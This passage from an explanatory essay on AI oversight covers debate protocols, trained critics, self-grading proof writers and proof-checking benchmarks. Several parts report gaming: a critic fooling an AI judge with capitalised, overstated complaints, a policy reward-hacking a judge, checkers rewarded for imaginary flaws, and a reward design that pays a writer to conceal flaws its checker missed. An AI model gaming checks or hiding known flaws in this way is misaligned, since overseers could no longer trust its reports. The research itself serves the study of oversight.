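5. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses the gap between this verdict and the estimator's probability.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Later rounds count for more, so a prover that has been honest throughout can win back anything it lost earlier to a dishonest estimator.

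Take the argument with 1,000 steps and one unknown flaw. The estimator says that the conclusion is certainly wrong and that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. These figures are consistent if it believes that exactly one step is wrong and has no idea which. The prover now has to show that one of the figures is off. If it picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, the judge will usually agree that the step is right, and the prover gains 0.001. One time in 1,000 it will pick the bad step and lose 0.999. Before the extra weight for later rounds, its average gain is

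$$0.999\times0.001-0.001\times0.999=0.$$

The estimator has defeated the argument without finding the flaw, just by honestly reporting its own uncertainty. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't see a bug can often estimate which parts of the program are likely to have bugs and ask for more tests.

This fails if the prover has information about the flaw's location that the estimator lacks. The proof avoids this by letting the estimator use all of the prover's abilities. In effect, the estimator can query the prover's own model about the steps, so it has any information the prover could use against it. This is a version of the informed oversight requirement that the judge's side should have the information the agent has.

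### Stability

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are right and the estimator is lying. It gives the same answers as before, 0% for the conclusion and 99.9% for each step. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but the honest prover can gain only 0.001 in the last round, so the protocol would reward this prover hardly more than it rewards a liar.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion can't change much because of small changes in the probabilities of its parts. They measure this with a number, $\rho$. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being different from the truth, then

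$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\epsilon.$$

An argument is stable when $\rho$ is small. In the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

A contrasting example is the claim that most studies of a drug found that it works. If 66 out of 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. For the claim to be certainly wrong, the supporting studies would need an average error probability of about a quarter, so $\rho$ is about 4. An estimator that denies the claim must therefore also be badly wrong about some of the studies, and the prover can penalize it for those errors.

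### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. In both, $d$ is the number of times the debaters split a claim.

The first half concerns an honest prover that has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. It earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. The second half concerns any prover at all, including one that builds unstable arguments out of questions that neither side can answer. For each such prover there is an estimator, not enormously more complex, that holds the prover's average reward to

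$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can make smaller by doing more work. A prover that is right on 70% of questions therefore earns only about 70% of what an honest prover with stable arguments could earn. If training reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes, and such arguments exist for nearly all questions, the prover will answer nearly all of them correctly.

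A prover without a stable argument loses, even if its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of error, since the protocol provides no way to tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. They also think judges should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still reward the wrong side on a particular one. The estimator must also handle every combination of right and wrong subclaims. Its size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a split, and this factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training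 finds an estimator nearly as good. The paper advises them to update the estimator several times for every prover update.

The paper's own history illustrates how hard it can be to find a flaw. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's six authors. The corrected version is from July 2026.

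### Where informal arguments are fragile

Stability is a reasonable assumption for a claim that rests on a lot of evidence pointing the same way. A city that wants to know whether a plan would save most passengers time can look at thousands of journeys, and a few errors won't matter unless the result is close. If 50 out of 99 journeys were faster under the plan, misjudging one of those 50 would reverse the answer.

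The assumption is much worse for the claim that a plan has no disastrous flaw. If every page of a 300-page plan has to be free of such flaws, then $\rho$ is 300, however carefully the prover has written each page. Adding evidence for a page makes that page's claim more secure, but the conclusion still needs all 300. A city can check 300 conditions one by one, but it couldn't check a million, and many of the worst consequences of a plan involve too many conditions to check.

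Mathematical proofs also need every step. Harth's seven claims give a $\rho$ of only 7, but a long proof may have a $\rho$ in the thousands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have a computer check formal proofs of the mathematical parts and a debate settle the rest. They don't know whether most important questions can be divided this way.

The other condition, that the prover knows the answer to every subclaim, may be harder for an intuitive proposer to meet. The veteran planner is right about the interchange, but she might get many of the smaller questions about it wrong. She then could not defend her prediction, even if someone else could write a stable argument for it. The last round also depends on human judgement, so the protocol, like Barstad's scoring rules, favours answers that agree with mistakes all the judges share. The paper leaves such systematic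 errors to future work.

### The cost of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the critic no longer has to estimate any probabilities. Li and Xun also helped correct the earlier theorem. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second, Bob, calculates $\rho$, the sensitivity of her argument to errors. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

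In one example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counted on her side don't belong there. Bob can pick one of the papers she counted at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a wrong one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If she says that 50 out of 99 support her, Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive instead.

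The chance of catching a false answer in a debate with $d$ levels is at least $1/\rho^d$. If each claim has 99 subclaims and the debate has three levels, the full tree has about 970,000 endpoints. If $\rho$ is 4, Bob catches the error at least once in every 64 debates on average, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it. The guarantee applies to every question, which improves on the earlier protocol. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

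Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn whether a step is right is to ask a person. For an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw, has to ask about at least 800 of them. Under that assumption, people have to either avoid sensitive arguments or do the search that Barnes and Christiano described.

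A real critic might do better, because a capable model can often tell that a step looks wrong before anyone asks a person. The proof doesn't cover this kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues mention Bob's own problem-solving ability as one possible way past their limit, but they have no protocol that uses it.

### Tests with trained models

Experiments from 2026 have begun to show how debate works in training, though mostly with simpler protocols. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second model criticised each solution, and an AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't show them to the judge.

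When the first model was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

The critic often pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible criticism because, in early runs without a limit, the critic fooled the judge and the first model's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit might also exclude some serious criticisms. The debate did not break arguments down level by level, so the results are encouraging about critics in general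 but provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) compared longer and shorter debates on code, logic and mathematics. Judges did as well with only a solution and the critic's first reply as they did with further rounds of rebuttal. This is disappointing for the theory, in which debaters use rebuttals to narrow a disagreement down to one small step. But the critic in this experiment could agree with the solution, so the debates were less adversarial than the ones in the theorems.

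In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate. They used questions about passages several thousand words long, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. They trained the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and trained the prover in every fifth iteration.

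Neither the prover nor the small estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate with the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, not just from using small models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The largest model they tried had 8 billion parameters and took four days to complete 120 iterations, and a prover that can't split a question into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so their models failed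 on ordinary reading questions before facing the kind of argument the protocol was designed to handle.

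## Models trained to find flaws in summaries, code and proofs

Debate depends on a critic that can find the flaw in an answer and show it to a judge. Some developers have trained critics without the rest of the debate. One model writes an answer, a second model (or the same one in another role) lists the answer's flaws, and a person or a training program uses the list.

William Saunders, who had proposed rewarding agents for explaining their tricks, later worked on an early critic at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked a language model to summarise one aspect of a story or article, such as the setting. One story was about a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". A summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique was that the story is set in a video game.

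In the main experiment, people wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Those who also saw eight criticisms from the model found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious. With the model's help, people criticised 78% of its own summaries, compared with 54% without it.

A person who sees eight criticisms may accept some bad ones, so a higher count is weak evidence that the help works. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Readers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers, so the help did not noticeably lower their quality. Readers with help still missed more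 than half of the hidden flaws, in a task that takes people about ten minutes at most.

### Knowing that an answer is bad

The same model had learned to write summaries, to estimate whether a summary contained a flaw, and to describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether it could describe everything it could detect. They compared three ways of getting a summary from it:

1. **Generation.** The model writes one summary.
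2. **Discrimination.** The model writes two and keeps the one it thinks less likely to contain a flaw.
3. **Critique.** The model writes two and criticises each. A person decides whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the summary with the less serious criticism wins.

One measure was how often people preferred the chosen summary to the model's first attempt, with a draw counting as half. Generation scores 50% by definition. Always choosing the better of two summaries scores 75%, because half the time the better one is the first attempt, which makes the comparison a draw.

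If the model could put everything it detected into words, the third method would do at least as well as the second. For summaries it did worse, by about as much for large models as for small ones. The gap also appeared for a logic puzzle, but it was reversed for adding six-digit numbers and for questions about a text. The third method even had a small advantage, since the person could discard the model's bad guesses.

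Some of what the model detected may not have been worth including in a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tend to be poor, which would help it predict a low grade without identifying any flaw in the summary itself.

The gap matters for any design that separates proposing from judging. If a model gives a transit plan a 10% chance of being sound but can't say why, the city is in the same position as it was with the veteran planner's warning. If the model does name a flaw, the city can check that one statement. The city could also use the 10% as a training signal, but the proposer would then learn to score well on an intuition that nobody has examined, much as the Atari agent learned to score well on a frozen reward model. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that training critics does not help with problems a model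 can't put into words, and thought these might be a core difficulty of alignment.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique computer programs by quoting parts of them and commenting on those parts. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. This is easy to confirm, since "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

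People who don't know what is wrong with a program can't easily rate critiques of it. McAleese and colleagues solved this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. The contractors described what each bug did and made sure an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then compared several critiques of the altered program, already knowing what a good critique should mention.

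Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes and over 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They were typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, but McAleese and colleagues were sure that some other people could do better than the models.

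The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and those that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real problem, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest

$$r+\lambda n,$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ is a number they set. Suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 3.0 and one with five comments has a score of 2.2. With $\lambda=0.2$ the short one wins by 3.4 to 3.2, and with $\lambda=0.4$ the long one wins by 4.2 to 3.8. They did not know which setting would be best for training.

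Part of the solution was to let reviewers edit CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some and seldom added any. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented ones. This division of work suits both the reviewers and the model, because recognising a false complaint about a short program is easier than finding a real bug in it. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines, and complaints about those may be hard to confirm.

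They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. The critic had found real problems that people had missed, but most of its critiques did not lower the rating substantially.

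### A checker for proofs in ordinary language

Running a program can show whether a reported bug is real, but a proof in ordinary mathematical language can't be run, and it often has no final answer to compare with the correct one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical errors. They set out to train a checker first and then use it to train a proof writer.

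They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematical competitions, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these on a scale with three levels:

- 1 for a complete proof in which every step is justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has small errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The checker can use the middle grade for slips like Harth's claim that a vector is greater than zero. The scale is stricter about cited results than Harth's judge, who could look up the theorem about eigenvalues. A proof that cites a result from a paper can't get a 1 unless it also proves that result.

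The checker reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it sees and gives a grade $s'$. If the mathematicians' grade was $s$, its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

A checker can earn this reward without finding the real flaw. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero in step 12. A checker that misses this but gives a 0 because of an imaginary error in step 4 earns the full reward.

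To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to review the first one's reports. Mathematicians graded a set of reports on whether the flaws existed and whether they justified the grade. The second checker learned to predict these judgements, and its score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became part of the first checker's reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

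$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct grade gets no reward if the second checker scores the reasons 0. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker also produced these quality scores, so some of the rise may reflect its biases rather than better reports.

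The second checker's task is easier because it only examines flaws the first checker has already pointed out. Shao and colleagues found that models needed fewer examples to learn this task than to learn to find flaws. The second checker catches invented flaws, but it can't catch real ones that the first checker missed.

### A writer that grades its own proof

The proof writer trains on the checker's grade. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the checker easily found flaws. They therefore made part of the reward depend on the self-assessment:

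$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z).$$

$R_Y$ is the checker's grade for the proof. $R_Z$ is the reward for the writer's self-assessment. It is the product of $R_{\text{score}}$, which measures how closely the writer's own grade matches the checker's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$, which measures the quality of the self-assessment's reasons.

| Checker's grade | Writer's own grade | Highest possible reward |
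|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that can't solve the problem scores best by admitting that. If it notices a flaw while assessing the proof, it can score higher by fixing the flaw before it finishes.

"Honest" here means agreeing with the checker. Suppose the writer notices a fatal flaw that the checker has missed, so the checker's grade is 1. The writer's reward is up to 1.00 if it doesn't disclose the flaw and 0.76 if it gives itself a 0. The reward therefore encourages the writer to admit flaws the checker would find anyway, but penalizes it for revealing those on which the checker most needs help. This is the informed oversight problem again, which the self-assessment can't solve. Solving it requires a checker whose ability to find flaws keeps pace with the writer's.

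As the writer improves, its errors become subtler, and mathematicians need longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the grading:

1. The checker examines each new proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a flaw, the second checker reviews the report several times, and the majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest grade hold up, the proof gets that grade. If no reported flaw holds up in any of them, it gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

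In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians completely, and spot checks found that its grades agreed well with theirs.

Repeating a check helps a great deal when the checker has some chance of detecting the flaw. If it detects a particular flaw 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts catches it is $1-0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%. If the checker can't detect the flaw at all, 64 attempts are no better than one. Repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, the proof will pass 64 independent checks only 27% of the time, so a system that requires unanimous approval needs a checker with a very low false-positive rate.

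### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The same model did all the writing and checking. Mathematicians who graded its best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved four of the six problems from China's 2024 national olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaw in its proof.

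Other developers soon reused the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a much smaller model that ran the same loop with 128 first attempts and 64 checks of each.

The 2026 IMO was a harder test, because the official graders marked the proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the chip company Nvidia entered. Three versions of one large model wrote 384 proofs of each problem. Two of the versions then checked every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. Otherwise it used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, for up to eight rounds. It chose between the finalists using a separate set of 48 judgements per proof.

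The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues followed most of DeepSeek's reward design but gave the writer's self-assessment no weight in the reinforcement learning. So gold was possible without that reward, though we can't tell from this result whether it would have helped.

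The system's own checkers had put the total at about 32, and so did a second jury of models that graded the proofs after the contest. The whole two-point difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues call it a "shared blind spot" of model-based checking. The error is small, but the second jury made it on the same problems, so its agreement would have reassured anyone who had no official grades to compare it with.

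The checkers did better on a later attempt at Problem 6. The system kept working on the problem after the contest and eventually wrote a proof that its checkers rated higher than its submission but still did not accept. Human mathematicians, grading without the official marking scheme, gave the new proof four points out of seven.

### Finding the first wrong step

A checker can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so many tests also require it to locate the error. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the usual task. The checker reads a proof with numbered steps and either calls it correct or gives the number of the first step that makes it unreliable. Binary accuracy measures how often the checker tells sound proofs from flawed ones. Exact accuracy also requires the right step number.

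In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on five collections of proofs and solutions in October 2026. They also trained a small checker with 4 billion parameters.

| Test | What the checker must get right | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Small trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | First wrong step, or that there is none | 71.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 74.7 |
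| ProcessBench | The same, in shorter solutions | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | First wrong step | 48.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Hard2Verify | Whether the whole proof is correct | 83.1 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Whether the proof deserves full marks | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The tests use different scoring formulas, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. On the last two, guessing would give about 50.

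The training data for the small checker came from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model wrote each step twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean, without feedback on whether the Lean version worked. Lean then found the first step that failed, and another model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code. The checker trained only on the ordinary-language steps. This method produced 152,005 labelled steps without human graders, and training on them gave better results on four of the five tests than training the same model on an older set of human labels.

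Some of those labels are doubtful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of the steps labelled wrong, without showing it the labels. In each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound, probably because the mathematics was right and the Lean code had failed. All four commercial models also disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. The models may have made the same mistake on some of these proofs, but the labels may be wrong on others, so a score of 80 on this test may understate what a model can do.

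The small checker's practical benefit was modest. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for picking at random.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AdvancedMathBench* that model-written proofs often contain a recoverable error before the fatal one, so a checker that stops at the first error may miss the one that matters. In their collection of 888 proofs, experts therefore marked recoverable and fatal errors separately, and a checker has to give reasons that match the experts' analysis.

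Requiring adequate reasons lowers the scores considerably. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% with adequate reasons, so its reasons were wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections. It also rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance in objecting to the omission of a detail that mathematicians normally leave out. A smaller test in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also requires a model to identify both where an error is and why it is an error. The test contains 16 attempts by AI systems at research-level problems, in which mathematicians found 24 errors.

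### Solving and checking

There is little point in separating the proposer from the checker if the checker can only judge proofs it could have found itself. One way to test whether checking depends on solving is to give the checker the solution. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models read solutions known to be wrong and had to name the first bad step. On one collection, GPT-4o was right 54% of the time without a correct solution and 64% of the time with one. On a harder collection, it was right 39% of the time without one and 44% with one, or 49% with a corrected version of the student's own attempt. A model specialised in mathematics did worse on the first collection when it had the solution. Not knowing the solution therefore explained only part of the models' difficulty, though these models are now old.

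A checker must be able to carry out the individual steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used proofs in which each line follows from the last by a stated rule. Models were worse at describing errors where the rule applies but the result is wrong than errors where the rule doesn't apply. A model can see directly that a rule doesn't apply, but to identify a wrong result it has to work out the correct one and compare the two. To notice that $(x+1)^2$ does not equal $x^2+x+1$, for example, a checker has to expand the square, which is much less work than finding the proof but is still part of it.

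Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better checker. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of their small model to get the right final answers to mathematical problems. Its success rate rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench rose only from 48.2 to 48.3, and it did slightly worse on the other four tests. The copy trained on checking instead reached 74.7 on LeanPRM-Bench. Getting final answers right is a narrow kind of problem-solving, though, and a model trained to write whole proofs might have learned more about checking them.

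To compare the two skills across models, Kong and colleagues had each model write proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and check 91 existing proofs. The table shows six of the eleven entries. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two before it, which is low if either is low.

| Model | Proofs written correctly | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for good reasons | Overall checking score |
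|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

The best proof writer was a mediocre checker overall, and the best checker wrote only about a third of its proofs correctly. Kong and colleagues compared the writing ranking with each checking ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The figure was 0.21 for overall checking, which could easily be chance with eleven entries. It was 0.78 for rejecting flawed proofs. It was −0.49 for accepting sound proofs, partly because weak models accept nearly everything.

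The 0.78 figure matters most for oversight, because accepting a bad proof usually does more harm than having to rewrite a good one. It suggests that finding errors and avoiding them draw on some of the same knowledge. But the figure comes from comparing general-purpose models that differ in many ways, and a model that is better at mathematics may be better at both tasks without either skill depending on the other.

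Training gives more direct evidence. Kong and colleagues started with a model that had written only 22% of the 31 proofs correctly. They trained it on about 2,000 expert analyses and rewarded it for reasons that matched the experts'. They included repaired proofs so that it wouldn't learn to reject everything. They also ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did, much as Ought had let one sceptic reject a claim. On 94 proofs it had not seen, it scored 82.1 overall for its verdicts alone. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was far better at writing proofs but scored 70.6.

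A checker can therefore outperform a much stronger solver. But the comparison favours the trained checker, because GPT-5.5 had no special training and no rule requiring eight approvals. The training proofs also came from problems in the same benchmark, so the checker may have learned from the experts' comments how to solve some of those problems.

To grade the checkers' reasons, Kong and colleagues used an even weaker solver, gpt-oss-120b, which wrote fewer than 6% of the 31 proofs correctly. It compared each checker's report with the experts' analysis, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. When it checked the proofs itself without that analysis, it gave good reasons for rejecting only about a third of the flawed ones.

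## How mathematicians check new proofs, including those written by AI in 2026

The tests of trained checkers treated mathematicians' verdicts as the right answers. Mathematicians routinely judge arguments they didn't think of, and some they never could have, so their habits are good evidence about what a judge needs. They seldom write those habits down, so researchers in mathematics education have had to watch them at work.

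### Reading a proof

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, observed eight mathematicians judging whether purported proofs were valid, then interviewed them about how they had decided. To check a step, they sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of it, sometimes settled for a looser argument, and sometimes tried examples.

Suppose a proof relies on the claim that a square number never leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. One reader might prove it by noting that the square of an even number $2k$ is $4k^2$, which leaves 0, and the square of an odd number $2k+1$ is $4k^2+4k+1$, which leaves 1. Another might square the numbers from 0 to 5, see the remainders 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and accept the claim. The second reader is right this time, but some patterns hold for many cases and then fail, so an expert also has to know when a few examples are enough.

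Mathematicians sometimes assess a proof without checking its steps. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011). To assess a colleague's proof, the interviewees might go through it line by line, divide it into blocks and see how the blocks fitted together, or rely on other mathematicians having read it.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians while they judged short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on "surface features", which suggests that they paid less attention to the logic. The mathematicians looked back and forth between lines more often, especially where the author had not said why a line followed, according to a 2016 article on Oxford University Press's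 blog. They were probably using the surrounding lines to work out the missing reason. A judge in Ought's experiment saw only one step and some quotations, and so could not look elsewhere for a missing reason.

### Do experts skim first?

Many of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said they often skim a proof before reading it line by line. One wanted an overview of its structure, and another wanted "the flow of it" before the details. If they are right, experts look for the idea of a proof before checking its steps.

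Inglis and Alcock searched their recordings for skimming and found no evidence of it. Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that it would be surprising if so many mathematicians were wrong about their own reading. Inglis and Alcock agreed, and accepted two possible explanations: researchers might have misunderstood what mathematicians mean by "skimming", or experts might skim only longer and harder proofs. To test the second, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of experts reading entire research papers and the proofs inside them, and again found no skimming (*Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, 2018).

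An eye tracker records where people look, not what they think about. Someone can read every line in order while thinking mainly about the overall plan, so the recordings don't rule out that experts try to find the proof's main idea first. But they do make it doubtful that experts can accurately describe how they check a proof. This is a difficulty for amplification, which needs a person to turn the judging into questions for helpers.

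### Experts who disagree

Inglis and Alcock also noticed that the mathematicians in their study sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) followed this up by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. People who had accepted it usually did not change their minds, even after reading a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

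The last result seems to count against Christiano's view that people can recognise a flaw once someone points it out, but the mathematicians may have seen the gap and thought it harmless. In calculus, for example, a writer may swap the order of a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is allowed. Readers can disagree about whether this is a missing proof or a routine step that anyone could fill in. Harth's judge faced the same decision about a vector "greater than zero". If this explains the result, the disagreement was about how much a proof may leave out, and a debate between two AI systems would not necessarily settle it.

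Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe an online study in which nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments. More than 98% gave the same verdict on three of them, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that consisted only of examples. They disagreed about the other two, with 62% accepting a proof that used a computer and 39% accepting one that consisted of a picture.

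Mathematicians also consider who wrote a proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians assessed six arguments that supposedly came from either colleagues or undergraduates. They judged identical arguments differently depending on who they thought had written them. Considering the author is reasonable when the reader knows the author's record, since a colleague who skips a step probably knows how to fill it in, while a student may not. But it gives little guidance for a proof written by a model that has learned to write like a mathematician.

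Whether a proof explains its result is a separate question from whether it is correct. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement about which ones explained it well.

Most of these studies used short proofs and few participants. They describe how experts read proofs but don't measure how often experts miss serious errors in new ones.

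### Kempe's two swaps

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years.

Kempe knew that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, assumed the rest of the map was already coloured with four colours, and tried to put the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can take the fourth, but the case where they use all four is harder.

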